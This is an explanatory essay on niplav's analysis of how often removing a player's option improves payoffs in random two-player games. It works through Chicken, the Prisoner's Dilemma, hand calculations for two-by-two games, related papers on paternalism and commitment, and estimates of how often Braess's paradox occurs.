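# niplav's "How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?": removing choices in random games

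## Why losing an option can help in a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each person gets depends on what the others choose as well. Oddly, a player in such a situation can end up better off after losing an option. In *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?*, posted on 21 September 2024 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision-making, niplav tried to find out how common this is. niplav generated small two-player games at random, deleted one option from one player, and compared the payoffs before and after. The player who lost the option usually gained in fewer than a third of the games, and the other player gained in about half.

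### Choosing alone

Even "fewer than a third" is a lot, if one starts from a person choosing alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Harmful Options*, stated the ordinary intuition: someone who is doing X, and who then gets the offer of a Y that they know to be worse, can go on doing X. So an extra option cannot hurt, and by the same reasoning losing one cannot help. If the lost option was the one they would have picked, they fall back on their second best. If it was any other, nothing changes. In symbols, let A be the full set of options, B a smaller set taken from it, and u(x) the value of option x to the chooser. Then

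max u(x) over B ≤ max u(x) over A,

because everything in B was already in A.

The argument that an extra option can't hurt assumes a chooser who knows what each option is worth, compares them without effort and then picks the best one. Most of Yudkowsky's essay is about people who don't meet these conditions. A chooser with limited computing power spends some of it on every additional option. An unbeatable chess program would take one line of code if its only legal move were the winning one. People also give in to temptations they would rather not have faced. A diner who picks one dessert from fourteen has passed up thirteen, and people tend to feel losses more sharply than gains. One reader of the essay added that extra options can hurt someone who chooses blindly. If there is a lady behind one door and a tiger behind another, adding a third door with a second tiger makes things worse,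 because the chooser can't tell which doors to ignore.

None of these reasons for wanting fewer options applies in niplav's games, because the players know every payoff and calculate without effort or error. So when a player gains from losing an option, the explanation has to involve the other player.

### A game where the better option is the problem

A normal-form game is a table. One player, whom niplav calls Abdullah, picks a row, and the other, Benjamin, picks a column at the same time. Each cell holds two numbers, Abdullah's payoff first and Benjamin's second, and each player wants only to maximize his own. Taking an option away from Abdullah means deleting a row.

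Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through a table with two rows (U and D, for up and down) and two columns (L and R, for left and right). With Abdullah in the row player's seat it looks like this:

| | Benjamin: L | Benjamin: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Abdullah: U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Abdullah: D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If Benjamin plays L, Abdullah gets 1 from U and 0 from D. If Benjamin plays R, Abdullah gets 3 from U and 2 from D. U is therefore a dominant option, meaning one that gives its owner more than any other, whatever the other player does. Benjamin has no dominant option, but he can see that Abdullah has one, so he expects U. Against U, Benjamin gets 1 from L and 0 from R, so he plays L, and both players get 1.

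The pair (U, L) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only his own. Abdullah would do better at (D, R), where he gets 2 and Benjamin still gets 1. But (D, R) is not stable, because if Benjamin plays R, Abdullah can move to U and get 3, leaving Benjamin with 0. Benjamin foresees this and avoids R.

If we remove U, Abdullah can only play D. Benjamin now prefers R, which gives him 1, to L, which gives him 0. He plays R, and Abdullah gets 2. Losing U has doubled Abdullah's payoff, even though U was better for him than D in every column.

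If U is removed and Benjamin keeps playing L, Abdullah's payoff falls from 1 to 0, as expected from the argument about the lone chooser. But Benjamin responds by switching to R, which raises Abdullah's payoff to 2. Abdullah ends up with a net gain of 1, entirely because Benjamin switched.

The same split works for any normal-form game. Write (s, t) for the equilibrium that the players reach before the deletion, (s′, t′) for the one they reach after it, and u for Abdullah's payoff. Then

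u(s′, t′) − u(s, t) = [u(s′, t) − u(s, t)] + [u(s′, t′) − u(s′, t)].

Only Abdullah's strategy changes in the first bracket. This bracket can't be positive, because (s, t) was an equilibrium and so Abdullah had no better reply to t. If he gains from the deletion, the second bracket, where only Benjamin's strategy changes, must be positive. A deletion therefore can't help Abdullah unless it changes what Benjamin plays. For example, deleting D from the table above doesn't help him, because Benjamin never expected D. Benjamin still plays L, and both payoffs stay at 1.

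Removing U helps Abdullah only if U is really gone and Benjamin knows it. As Conitzer notes, Abdullah would gain nothing by merely announcing that he will play D, because he could always get 1 more by playing U. Benjamin would anticipate that and play L anyway. If U were removed without Benjamin knowing, he would still play L, and Abdullah would get 0, less than he got before the removal.

### Chicken

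niplav uses the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. The post includes no payoffs. The ones below are a common classroom choice and appear in Martin's (2015) university course notes and the University of Minnesota's lecture slides, *Game theory (Ch. 17.5)*.

| | Benjamin: swerve | Benjamin: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Abdullah: swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
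| **Abdullah: straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Neither driver has a dominant option, because going straight is better against a driver who swerves (1 rather than 0) and swerving is better against one who goes straight (−1 rather than −10). This gives two equilibria. If Abdullah goes straight and Benjamin swerves, neither wants to change, because Abdullah would drop from 1 to 0 and Benjamin from −1 to −10. The same holds with the roles reversed.

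There is also a third, in mixed strategies. A player with a mixed strategy chooses among his options at random with fixed probabilities, and we then judge an option by its expected payoff, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by how likely each one is. A player is only willing to randomize between two options if they pay the same on average (otherwise he would just take the better one). So suppose Benjamin goes straight with probability p. Abdullah's expected payoffs are

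- from going straight: −10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 11p
- from swerving: −1p + 0(1 − p) = −p

These are equal when 1 − 11p = −p, which gives p = 0.1. The game is symmetric, so Abdullah's probability is also 0.1. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in ten and has an expected payoff of −0.1, and they crash in one game out of a hundred on average. Each driver's probability is the one that leaves the other driver indifferent between the two choices.

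Deleting Abdullah's "swerve" leaves only the bottom row. Benjamin then gets −1 by swerving or −10 by going straight, so swerving is dominant for him. Abdullah gets 1 and Benjamin gets −1. Deleting Abdullah's "straight" instead leaves only the top row, where Benjamin gets 0 by swerving or 1 by going straight. He goes straight, so Abdullah gets −1 and Benjamin gets 1.

In Chicken, Abdullah therefore gets his best result if he loses the option to swerve, and the worst result of the original game's equilibria if he loses his other option. This works slightly differently from Conitzer's table, where deleting U made a previously unstable outcome stable. In Chicken, Abdullah's win was already an equilibrium, and deleting "swerve" removes the other two equilibria.

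How much Abdullah gains depends on what would have happened otherwise. If he would have swerved, losing the ability to do so is worth 2 to him. If the two would have played the mixed equilibrium, it is worth 1.1, and if Benjamin would have swerved anyway, it is worth nothing. To count how often a deletion helps, one must decide how to treat games like this one, which have several equilibria and no indication of which the players would reach.

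### Petra and the steering wheel

niplav was interested in this because of its bearing on paternalism, the practice of restricting people's choices for their own good. The usual defences of paternalism rest on the sort of failing that Yudkowsky discussed, where people predictably choose badly or cannot resist what they know is bad for them. niplav offers a further possible justification that requires no such failing. Suppose a third party, Petra, favours Abdullah and removes the steering wheel from his car before the game. Abdullah can no longer swerve, so Benjamin has to, and Abdullah wins. Petra has helped Abdullah, who was not about to make a mistake, by changing the choice that Benjamin faces.

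I would not lean on this example too heavily, one might say on niplav's behalf, since it is plainly a toy.

 

Still, Petra's intervention fits poorly with the stated aim "to bring about Pareto-improved games". A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and none worse off, but Benjamin gets −1, which is less than he would have had in the mixed equilibrium and far less than if he had won. At best, the intervention removes the risk of a crash and raises the players' combined payoff from −0.2 in the mixed equilibrium to 0. Conitzer's table would have suited the argument better, because deleting U there would raise Abdullah's payoff from 1 to 2 without lowering Benjamin's.

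Petra also has to know which option to remove. If she jams Abdullah's wheel so that his car can only turn, she has deleted "straight", and Benjamin can win by driving straight himself. One reader who commented on *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* wondered why an outsider should be able to impose limits when the players cannot bind themselves in advance. If Abdullah can pull off his own steering wheel and wave it out of the window, he doesn't need Petra. Her help matters only if he cannot bind himself or cannot convince Benjamin that he has.

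niplav suggests minimum wage laws as a less artificial example. When workers can accept low pay, employers have reason to offer it. If workers can't accept it, an employer who wants the work done has to offer more, and this higher offer corresponds to Benjamin's swerve. niplav makes this argument while "disregarding potential effects from increased unemployment", an important caveat because an employer can also respond by not hiring. Suppose the minimum is 15 an hour. An employer to whom an hour's work is worth 20 will still hire. One to whom it is worth 12 will not, and a worker who would have accepted 11 is out of a job. Which response has the larger effect in practice depends on the labour market and can't be determined from the game table.

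A minimum wage also differs from the table because it rules out every wage below the minimum for all workers at once and binds employers too, whereas Abdullah loses a single row and Benjamin keeps all his columns. The post's other example, Braess's paradox, in which closing a road can shorten everyone's journey, differs in a similar way because the closure takes a route away from every driver. These are all cases that niplav chose because removing options helps in them, so they don't show how often it would help in a game not chosen for that reason.

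## How the simulation works and what it found

To find out how often removal helps in games that nobody picked for the purpose, niplav used a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a frequency by generating many random cases and counting. Each case in *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* goes through the same steps:

1. Fill a table of a given size with random payoffs for both players.
2. Find all its Nash equilibria and average each player's payoff over them, with equal weight on each equilibrium.
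3. Delete one of Abdullah's rows.
4. Find the equilibria of the smaller table and average again.
5. Count an improvement for a player if the new average is strictly higher than the old one.

The payoffs come from a fixed range, but its width doesn't affect the count. Doubling all of a player's payoffs, or adding 10 to each, leaves the equilibria where they were and doesn't change which of the two averages is higher. It also makes no difference which row niplav deletes. The payoffs are random, so the top row is on average no better or worse than the bottom one, and deleting either amounts to removing an option without regard to its payoffs.

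In Chicken, for example, Abdullah's three equilibrium payoffs of 1, −1 and −0.1 average about −0.03. If he loses "swerve", his average rises to 1, which counts as an improvement. If he loses "straight", it falls to −1. Benjamin starts from the same average, but his falls to −1 when Abdullah loses "swerve" and rises to 1 when Abdullah loses "straight". Deleting U from Conitzer's table counts as an improvement only for Abdullah, because Benjamin's payoff stays the same.

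### Finding every equilibrium

The averages are right only if the list of equilibria is complete and has no repeats. niplav computed the list by vertex enumeration in nashpy, a Python library for two-player games.

In Chicken, Benjamin's strategies lie on a line from never going straight to always going straight. Abdullah's best reply is to go straight if Benjamin does so less than one time in ten, and to swerve if Benjamin does so more often. The vertices are the two ends of the line and the point at one in ten, where Abdullah's best reply changes. If Benjamin had three options, his strategies would fill a triangle, and the vertices would be the corners of the regions where each of Abdullah's replies is best.

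The program then tests every pair of vertices, one for each player. As Knight (2025) explains in *Nashpy Documentation*, a pair is an equilibrium if each player uses only options that are best replies to the other player's strategy. Chicken has three vertices for each driver and so nine pairs, of which three are equilibria.

niplav decided against another method, the Lemke–Howson algorithm, because it returned duplicates. This algorithm moves from vertex to vertex and stops at the first equilibrium it reaches. One can run it again from a different starting option to look for more, but different starts often lead to the same place. In a three-by-three example in the textbook chapter *Best response polytopes*, all six starts end at one equilibrium, which vertex enumeration lists once.

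An equilibrium that appears twice in the list would get double weight in the average. Deleting the repeats would not fully correct the average, because the algorithm can also miss equilibria, as Knight warns. In Chicken, the four possible starts find each pure equilibrium twice and never find the mixed one, so Abdullah's average would come out as 0 instead of −0.03.

Vertex enumeration can miss equilibria when payoffs tie. Knight gives an example in which two of the row player's options are identical. The player can split probability between them in any proportion, so there are infinitely many equilibria, but the program returns only two. Such ties almost never happen if payoffs can take any value in a range, but they would be common if payoffs were whole numbers from a short list.

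Rounding errors are probably a bigger practical concern. One of the probabilities nashpy prints in *Best response polytopes* is about −2 × 10⁻¹⁷, where the exact answer is zero. When a deletion changes nothing, an error of that size could make the new average look strictly higher than the old one. A program that counts strict increases should therefore ignore very small differences. The post doesn't mention whether niplav's program ignores them, and if it doesn't, the reported frequencies are too high.

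### The results, and why Benjamin gains more often

niplav ran the simulation for tables of different sizes and plotted the results. The text gives only rounded figures (usually under a third for Abdullah, about half for Benjamin) and no sample size, but it does describe how the results vary. Abdullah gains most often when both players have many options, for example six each. When he has many and Benjamin has few, losing one usually doesn't help him. Benjamin gains more often than Abdullah, especially if Benjamin has many options himself.

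niplav doesn't explain these patterns, but some of them follow from how equilibria work. If Benjamin had only one column, Abdullah would be choosing alone and could never gain from a deletion. With more columns, Benjamin has more ways to respond, and Abdullah can only gain through Benjamin's response. Barring ties, the two players also use equally many options in any equilibrium. If Abdullah has six rows and Benjamin two columns, no equilibrium uses more than two of the six rows, so a blind deletion will most often hit a row that Abdullah wasn't using. The old equilibrium then survives, and his average can change only if other equilibria appear or disappear.

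The gap between the two players has a different cause. Suppose that play moves from one equilibrium, (s, t), to another, (s′, t′), and write v for Benjamin's payoff. We can split his change in payoff in the same way as Abdullah's:

v(s′, t′) − v(s, t) = [v(s′, t) − v(s, t)] + [v(s′, t′) − v(s′, t)].

In the first bracket, Abdullah changes his strategy, which may help or hurt Benjamin. In the second, Benjamin adjusts to Abdullah's new strategy, which can't make Benjamin worse off because t′ is his best reply to s′. Abdullah's change of strategy, by contrast, could never raise his own payoff by itself, so he gains only if Benjamin's response outweighs any loss from that change.

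### Two options each

One reader asked why the plots began with three-by-three tables, given that Chicken is two-by-two. niplav agreed to rerun the analysis with two-by-two games included, but the written findings don't include a separate result for them. Most of the answer for two-by-two games can be worked out by hand. The fractions below assume only that all payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution.

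| Situation | Share of deletions | Abdullah gains in | Benjamin gains in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah loses a dominant option | 1/4 | 1/12 of these | 1/2 of these |
| Abdullah keeps a dominant option | 1/4 | none | none |
| Only Benjamin has a dominant option | 1/4 | none | 1/4 of these |
| No dominant options, three equilibria | 1/8 | at least 1/2 of these | at least 1/2 of these |
| No dominant options, one mixed equilibrium | 1/8 | 1/6 of these | 5/6 of these |

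Conitzer's table, with U deleted, belongs in the top row. Abdullah gains there only if Benjamin switches columns, which happens half the time, and the new cell pays Abdullah more than the old one. If one of Abdullah's options is dominant, his four payoffs can come in six orders, and only one of them meets the second condition. His chance of gaining is therefore 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12.

Most of Abdullah's gains come from games like Chicken, which have three equilibria, two of which involve no randomizing. He gains whenever the equilibrium that survives is the better of those two for him, which happens half the time. He sometimes gains in the other half too, but how often depends on the distribution of payoffs, so the totals are ranges.

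Across all rows, between 10% and 17% of deletions benefit Abdullah, 37.5% change nothing for either player, and the rest, roughly half, leave Abdullah worse off. Benjamin gains from between 35% and 42% of deletions. These frequencies are lower than those niplav reports for larger tables, but Benjamin still gains at least twice as often as Abdullah.

### Do more options mean more power?

niplav draws a political conclusion from the results. Benjamin tends to gain when Abdullah loses an option, and more so when Benjamin has many options, so powerful players have reason to favour paternalism over weaker ones. On this view a paternalist government resembles "a mechanism designer with a bulldozer". (Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested players produce a desired outcome.)

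This conclusion treats having many options as having power. Another reader tried to apply the idea to the minimum wage, assuming that many options for Abdullah meant many job offers, and asked what many options would mean for Benjamin, the employer. Plausibly, an employer has many options if there are plenty of other applicants or if machines could do the work, and such an employer is powerful in the ordinary sense. But in niplav's own example, the minimum wage forces the employer to pay more, so a powerful Benjamin would have reason to oppose it. Whether he wants a restriction depends on which of Abdullah's options it would remove.

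In random tables, extra options help the player who has them, on average. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of two draws averages 0.67 and the best of six averages 0.86. Outside random tables the link is weaker. A tenant who can choose among six equally bad flats is not in a strong position, and in Chicken the driver who can't swerve has fewer options but wins. A powerful player may also be able to choose which option the other player loses, but the simulation measures only how often Benjamin gains from a deletion that nobody chose.

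### Deleting options on purpose

Two theoretical papers from 2026 study institutions that do choose. Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026), in *Changing the Game*, begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect:

| | Benjamin: cooperate | Benjamin: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Abdullah: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Abdullah: defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is dominant for both players, so each gets 1. If an institution makes defection impossible for both of them, each gets 3.

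This outcome depends on restricting both players. Suppose we delete "defect" for Abdullah only, as niplav's procedure might. Benjamin still prefers 4 to 3, so he defects. His payoff rises from 1 to 4, and Abdullah's falls from 1 to 0. If we delete "cooperate" for Abdullah instead, nothing changes. Neither deletion helps Abdullah, even though this game is a textbook example of restrictions helping everyone.

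Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues also make a different assumption about games with several equilibria. They assume that players stay in their current equilibrium for as long as it remains one, whereas niplav gives all equilibria equal weight. If Abdullah already wins every round of Chicken, deleting his option to swerve leaves his payoff at 1 under their rule, but raises his average payoff from −0.03 to 1 under niplav's.

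If players stay where they are, making another outcome more attractive may not be enough to move them. In one example from *Changing the Game*, Abdullah and Benjamin both use an old technology and get 3 each. They would get 5 each if both used a new one, but a player who switches alone gets 1. A tax of 1 on the old technology still leaves 2 for staying, so neither switches. The tax would have to be more than 2 to change that. Removing the old technology from Abdullah's options alone would also work, because Benjamin would then get 5 by switching and 0 by staying.

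The paper's general result on deletion is less informative than these examples. Under this result, a deletion moves the players to a new equilibrium if it destroys the old one and leaves exactly one, which must also be efficient among the outcomes still available. But the players then have no other equilibrium to move to, and the new one need not be better for everyone. For example, Abdullah ends up with 0 when only he loses "defect" in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That deletion meets all of the conditions, if "efficient" means that no remaining outcome would help one player without hurting the other.

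*Why Efficient Reforms Fail*, a companion paper by Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi (2026), argues that a government can reduce the probability of an option being chosen to zero only by deleting it. The players in its model choose better options more often but not always, so every available option keeps some probability, however heavily the government taxes it. niplav's players make no errors, so for them a large enough tax works just as well as deletion. In Conitzer's table, a fine of 1.5 for playing U would make D dominant for Abdullah. Benjamin would respond with R, and Abdullah would get 2 without paying the fine.

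The companion paper also lets the players vote on changes to their game, whereas niplav's Petra asks nobody. If a change needs everyone's approval, a self-interested Abdullah would veto a ban on "defect" that applied only to him, but both players would accept one that applied to both. A spiteful player can still block the shared ban, even though it is worth 2 to each player. If Benjamin counts every unit that Abdullah gains as a loss of 1.5 to himself, he values the ban at 2 − 3 = −1 and votes against it.

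## What counts as help, and how far the answer depends on it

In niplav's count, a deletion helps a player if it strictly raises his payoff, averaged over all equilibria. Two-by-two games are small enough to show by hand how much a different definition would change the results. The calculation below, which is not niplav's, uses the same assumptions and shows where the two-by-two figures above come from.

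### The two-by-two case by hand

Row 1 is the row that Abdullah keeps, and row 2 is the row he loses. Column 1 is the column that gives Benjamin the higher payoff against row 1, so he picks it after the deletion. Every deletion therefore ends in the cell at row 1, column 1, and we only have to compare this cell with what the players got before.

What the players got before the removal depends on three other best replies: Abdullah's to column 1, Abdullah's to column 2, and Benjamin's to row 2. Each is equally likely to be either of two moves, so there are eight equally likely cases.

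| Abdullah's reply to column 1 | Abdullah's reply to column 2 | Benjamin's reply to row 2 | Equilibria before the deletion | Abdullah gains | Benjamin gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | row 1 | either (two cases) | row 1, column 1 | never | never |
| row 1 | row 2 | column 1 | row 1, column 1 | never | never |
| row 2 | either (two cases) | column 1 | row 2, column 1 | never | 1/2 |
| row 2 | row 2 | column 2 | row 2, column 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
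| row 2 | row 1 | column 2 | one, mixed | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| row 1 | row 2 | column 2 | three | p | p |

In the first three cases the players were already in the final cell, so nothing changes. In the next two, Benjamin plays column 1 before and after, and Abdullah loses his better reply to it. Benjamin moves from his best cell in row 2 to his best cell in row 1, which is as likely to be an improvement as not.

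Conitzer's table with U deleted belongs to the case where play starts at row 2, column 2. Benjamin always switches columns in this case, so Abdullah gains in one of the six possible orderings of his payoffs.

If the only equilibrium is mixed, Abdullah's payoff in it is a weighted average of his two payoffs in row 1. He therefore gains if his payoff in column 1 is the larger of the two, which again happens in one ordering out of six. Benjamin's mixed payoff is a weighted average of his two payoffs in column 1, so he gains if his payoff in row 1 is the larger, which happens in five orderings out of six.

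The remaining case has three equilibria, and in it each player gains with a probability p of at least 1/2. Varying p from 1/2 to 1 gives the ranges reported above for each player, and both gain in 6 to 15% of games. If payoffs are spread evenly over a range, p is about 0.62, so Abdullah gains in 12% of games, Benjamin in 37%, and both in 7.5%.

The average payoffs show the asymmetry more clearly. With payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, each player gets 0.64 on average before the deletion. Afterwards, Benjamin takes the better of two random payoffs, which averages 0.67. Abdullah gets his payoff in the cell Benjamin picked, which averages 0.5 because Benjamin chooses without regard to Abdullah's payoff. The deletion often removes the option Abdullah would have used, while Benjamin keeps all of his options and so has no such systematic loss.

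### Ties, sizes and the choice of row

niplav's measure has only two outcomes, improvement and no improvement, and a deletion that changes nothing falls under the second. "Helps in under a third of games" therefore doesn't mean "harms in over two thirds". The difference matters most for Benjamin. With evenly spread payoffs in two-by-two games, he fails to gain in 63% of deletions, which sounds bad for him, but he actually loses in only 26%.

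A frequency also ignores the size of gains and losses. A deletion that raised Abdullah's payoff by 10 in one game out of ten and lowered it by 0.1 in the other nine would score only 10%, though it would clearly be worth making. But in random two-by-two games, Abdullah loses 0.14 on average and Benjamin gains only 0.03, so for Abdullah, at least, the frequency and the average lead to the same conclusion.

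niplav also deletes a row without looking at the payoffs, which no sensible paternalist would do. Suppose that Petra knows the payoffs and may delete either of Abdullah's two rows or leave the game alone. In the eighth of games that have three equilibria, one of the two deletions always helps him. One does in a third of the games whose only equilibrium is mixed (another eighth), and in a twelfth of the games where he has a dominant option (half of all games). This adds up to 5/24, or 21% of games, compared with 12% for a blind deletion. With six rows to choose from, I'd expect the advantage of choosing to be larger.

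### Which equilibrium, and whose gain

niplav also openly assumes that all equilibria should be weighted equally. This would make no difference in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that this isn't true of two-player games in general. Under niplav's rule, a mixed equilibrium that real players might never find counts as much as an obvious one.

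In two-by-two games, the weighting affects only the case with three equilibria. The table shows the totals under different treatments of that case. The first row assumes evenly spread payoffs, and the other rows hold for any continuous distribution.

| What we compare the surviving outcome with | Abdullah gains in | Benjamin gains in |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all three equilibria (niplav's rule) | 12% | 37% |
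| The average of the two non-random equilibria | 10% | 35% |
| The mixed equilibrium | 15% | 40% |
| The equilibrium that Abdullah likes best | 4% | 32% |

Benjamin's figure barely changes, but Abdullah's varies by a factor of more than three. Most of Abdullah's gains come from games like Chicken, where he has nothing to gain if he would have got his favourite equilibrium anyway.

The stated motive of *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* was to find Pareto improvements, but the post reports each player's results separately. If Abdullah gains in 30% of games and Benjamin in 50%, both could gain in anywhere from 0 to 30% of games. In random games without ties, a deletion that changes one player's payoff almost always changes the other's, so a Pareto improvement means that both gain. This happens in 7.5% of deletions in two-by-two games with evenly spread payoffs. Even then, only the players'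 average payoffs have to rise, so a player can still end up worse off than in the equilibrium he would have reached without the deletion. The stricter notion of a safe Pareto improvement rules this out.

### The objection about the distribution of games

One reader commented that the result "seems really dependent on the distribution of games and choices faced by participants". The reader later added that they were worried about applying the result too directly to the real world, and found the exploration itself interesting.

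In two-by-two games with independent payoffs, the choice of payoff distribution hardly matters. Everything in the calculation except p depends only on the order of the payoffs, so changing the distribution moves each player's frequency by a few percentage points.

The answer depends mainly on the assumption that the two players' payoffs are independent. In a zero-sum game, Abdullah's equilibrium payoff is the most he can guarantee himself, and having fewer rows can't raise it. So he never gains from a deletion, while Benjamin gains in two thirds of random two-by-two zero-sum games. At the other extreme, if both players always receive the same payoff, they gain or lose together, and between a sixth and a third of deletions help them both by removing an equilibrium in which they might have got stuck. Abdullah's chance of gaining can be zero or well above the 12% found for independent payoffs,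 depending on how far the players' interests coincide. Drivers, employers and governments don't have independent random interests, so I think the reader's worry is justified.

### Braess's paradox

Braess's paradox, which niplav mentions as another case where removing options helps, allows a further test because researchers have estimated its frequency under very different assumptions. Chung, Young and Zhao give a simple example in *Braess's Paradox in Expanders*. All traffic must take one of two routes from s to t. The upper route starts with a road that takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it, and ends with a road that always takes one hour. The lower route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Traffic splits evenly, so every trip takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 hours.

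Now suppose a new road connects the midpoints of the two routes and takes no time to drive. Drivers can use it to combine the two congestible roads and avoid both one-hour roads. A congestible road never takes more than an hour, so everyone does this, and every trip takes 1 + 1 = 2 hours. Closing the new road would save everyone half an hour.

A road doesn't have to be closed for drivers to benefit. In an example from *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*, making one road slow enough that nobody uses it cuts every trip from 21 minutes to 20.

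Some of the difficulties with niplav's measure disappear in traffic networks where all drivers have the same origin and destination. Every driver's trip takes equally long in equilibrium, so closing a road helps all drivers if it helps one. The equilibrium travel time is also unique, so there is no need to decide how to weight different equilibria. The choice of networks is still a difficulty.

Steinberg and Zangwill (1983) derived conditions for the paradox in general networks and concluded, in *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox*, that it is "about as likely to occur as not occur". Hwang and Cho (2015), in *The Classical Braess Paradox Problem Revisited*, explain that this result assumes that travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic and that there is only one equilibrium division of drivers among routes. Under these assumptions, the change in travel time is a ratio of two determinants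 multiplied by the traffic on the new route. Whether the paradox occurs depends on whether this change is positive or negative, which is presumably where the even odds come from. Hwang and Cho object that real networks usually have many equilibrium divisions.

Zverovich (2018), in *The Likelihood of Braess' Paradox in Traffic Networks*, found much lower odds by drawing the roads at random. The network has the same shape as in the example: roads 1 and 2 form the upper route, roads 4 and 5 the lower one, and road 3 connects the midpoints. Road i takes αᵢ when empty, plus βᵢ for each unit of traffic. Let

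x = α₂ − α₃ − α₅ and y = α₄ − α₁ − α₃.

On empty roads, x is the time that a driver halfway along the upper route saves by taking roads 3 and 5 instead of road 2. Similarly, y is the time saved by reaching the lower midpoint through roads 1 and 3 instead of road 4. The paradox occurs at some level of traffic exactly when

β₁β₅ > β₂β₄, β₁x + β₂y > 0, and β₄x + β₅y > 0.

If the βs are independent draws from one distribution, the first condition holds half the time. The other two conditions hold if both savings are positive and fail if both are negative. The probability of the paradox therefore lies between half the chance that both savings are positive and half the chance that at least one is positive. For empty-road times spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bounds are 2.5% and 14.2%.

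To get closer estimates, Zverovich simulated up to a million networks for each distribution:

| Distribution of empty-road times | Networks with the paradox |
|---|---|
| Lognormal, extremely skewed towards long times | 14% |
| Exponential | 9–11% |
| Erlang-2 | 6–7% |
| Uniform | 5–6% |
| Erlang-4 | 3% |
| Erlang-16 | about 0.06% |
| Erlang-28 | about 0.002% |

An Erlang-k time is the sum of k independent exponential times, so as k grows, roads differ less in length relative to their average. Once they are all about equally long, a detour over two roads almost never beats a single road, and the paradox vanishes. The distribution of the βs hardly mattered. Zverovich considers Erlang-2 realistic for British-style motorways and class A roads, and puts the probability at 6%.

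All of these figures include any network where the paradox occurs at *some* level of traffic, and the range can be narrow. Zverovich and Avineri, in *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network*, give an example where it occurs only between 500 and 1,500 vehicles. At 1,000 vehicles, the connecting road lengthens every trip from 20 minutes to 22.5. At 400, it shortens the trip from 17 minutes to 15.5, and above 1,500 nobody uses it. The frequency would be lower than the table suggests if we asked about today's traffic on a given network.

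### From one road to any set of roads

Results for large networks appear to contradict these low figures. Valiant and Roughgarden proved that a large random network has, with high probability, some level of traffic at which removing some set of roads shortens trips by a constant factor. Their networks were dense, and each road's travel time was a straight-line function of its traffic, with random coefficients. Chung and colleagues extended the result to expanders, networks in which every group of junctions has many neighbours outside it. These can be much sparser, with a constant average number of roads per junction, but they need about as many roads at the origin as at the destination. Crossing the middle of such a network takes almost no time, so the whole network behaves roughly like a large version of the two-route example.

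These theorems don't contradict Zverovich's 6%, because they are about whether *any* set of closures would help, while the 6% is the chance that closing one particular road would. Petra's 21% and the blind 12% differ in the same way, but a large network offers vastly more sets to choose from. Fotakis, Kaporis and colleagues recall in *Resolving Braess's Paradox in Random Networks* that even approximating the best set is computationally intractable in general. They give an algorithm that comes close on many of the random networks where the paradox is known to occur, and that runs fast if the network is fairly sparse and traffic is light.

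The evidence on single roads in large networks is mixed. Zverovich conjectures that the probability is small. Lu and Miller (2026), in *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks*, computed the exact share of possible extra roads that could cause the paradox for at least some choice of travel times. They studied one-way street grids of up to 100 by 100 blocks, where all the streets are alike and traffic runs from one corner to the opposite one. The share peaks at 4.1%, in grids about twice as long as they are wide, and is zero in square grids smaller than 7 by 7. A harmful road has to lead forward along one axis and backward along the other. Lu and Miller also showed that in any network with straight-line travel times, an extra road can lengthen total travel time by at most a third, as it does in the two-route example. On square grids, the limit is about 21%.

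By contrast, *Nonlocal failures in complex supply networks by single link additions* (2013) reports that the paradox is common in models of supply networks. The study counted the single links whose addition causes it, averaging over a hundred random networks of each type. The probability grew with the size of the network and hardly depended on its layout. Flows in these models don't come from drivers choosing routes, which may explain part of the difference.

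Whether removing a link helps can depend as much on the measure of performance as on the network. *The Kemeny-Braess Paradox in Random Graphs* (2026) compares two measures of how well connected a network of n points is, both based on a walker who moves through it at random. The spectral gap reflects how quickly the walker's position stops depending on the starting point. By this measure, dense random networks appear to contain many instances of the paradox, meaning links whose removal would help. Kemeny's constant is the average time the walker needs to reach a randomly chosen destination. By this measure, once points have more than about 3.3 log n links each on average, almost certainly no link's removal would help.

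## Giving up options on purpose: commitment, disarmament and bargaining

So far, someone other than the player has always removed the option. This leaves unanswered one reader's question about niplav's post, which was why a player who would gain from losing an option doesn't give it up himself.

One answer is that people are slow to see the advantage. In the bargaining experiment reported in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, a player could commit to not seeing the other player's demand. This can help because a player can't give in to a demand they haven't seen. Participants learned to make this commitment, but only after substantial time. An outsider like Petra who already understood the game could have made it for them at the start.

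Promises also have to be credible, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that reputation or a legal contract can make them so. Outside enforcement, they add, more or less requires that others can tell from the play whether a player kept his word. A court that enforces Abdullah's contract does the same job as Petra, but at his request.

### What a commitment is worth

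In Conitzer's table, losing U raised Abdullah's payoff from 1 to 2. He can do better by committing to a mixed strategy, playing D slightly more than half the time and U otherwise, if Benjamin knows about it. Benjamin gets 1 from L when Abdullah plays U and 1 from R when Abdullah plays D. Since D is more likely, Benjamin picks R. Abdullah then gets 3 almost half the time and 2 otherwise, about 2.5 on average. Deleting a row could not achieve this, because the strategy uses both rows.

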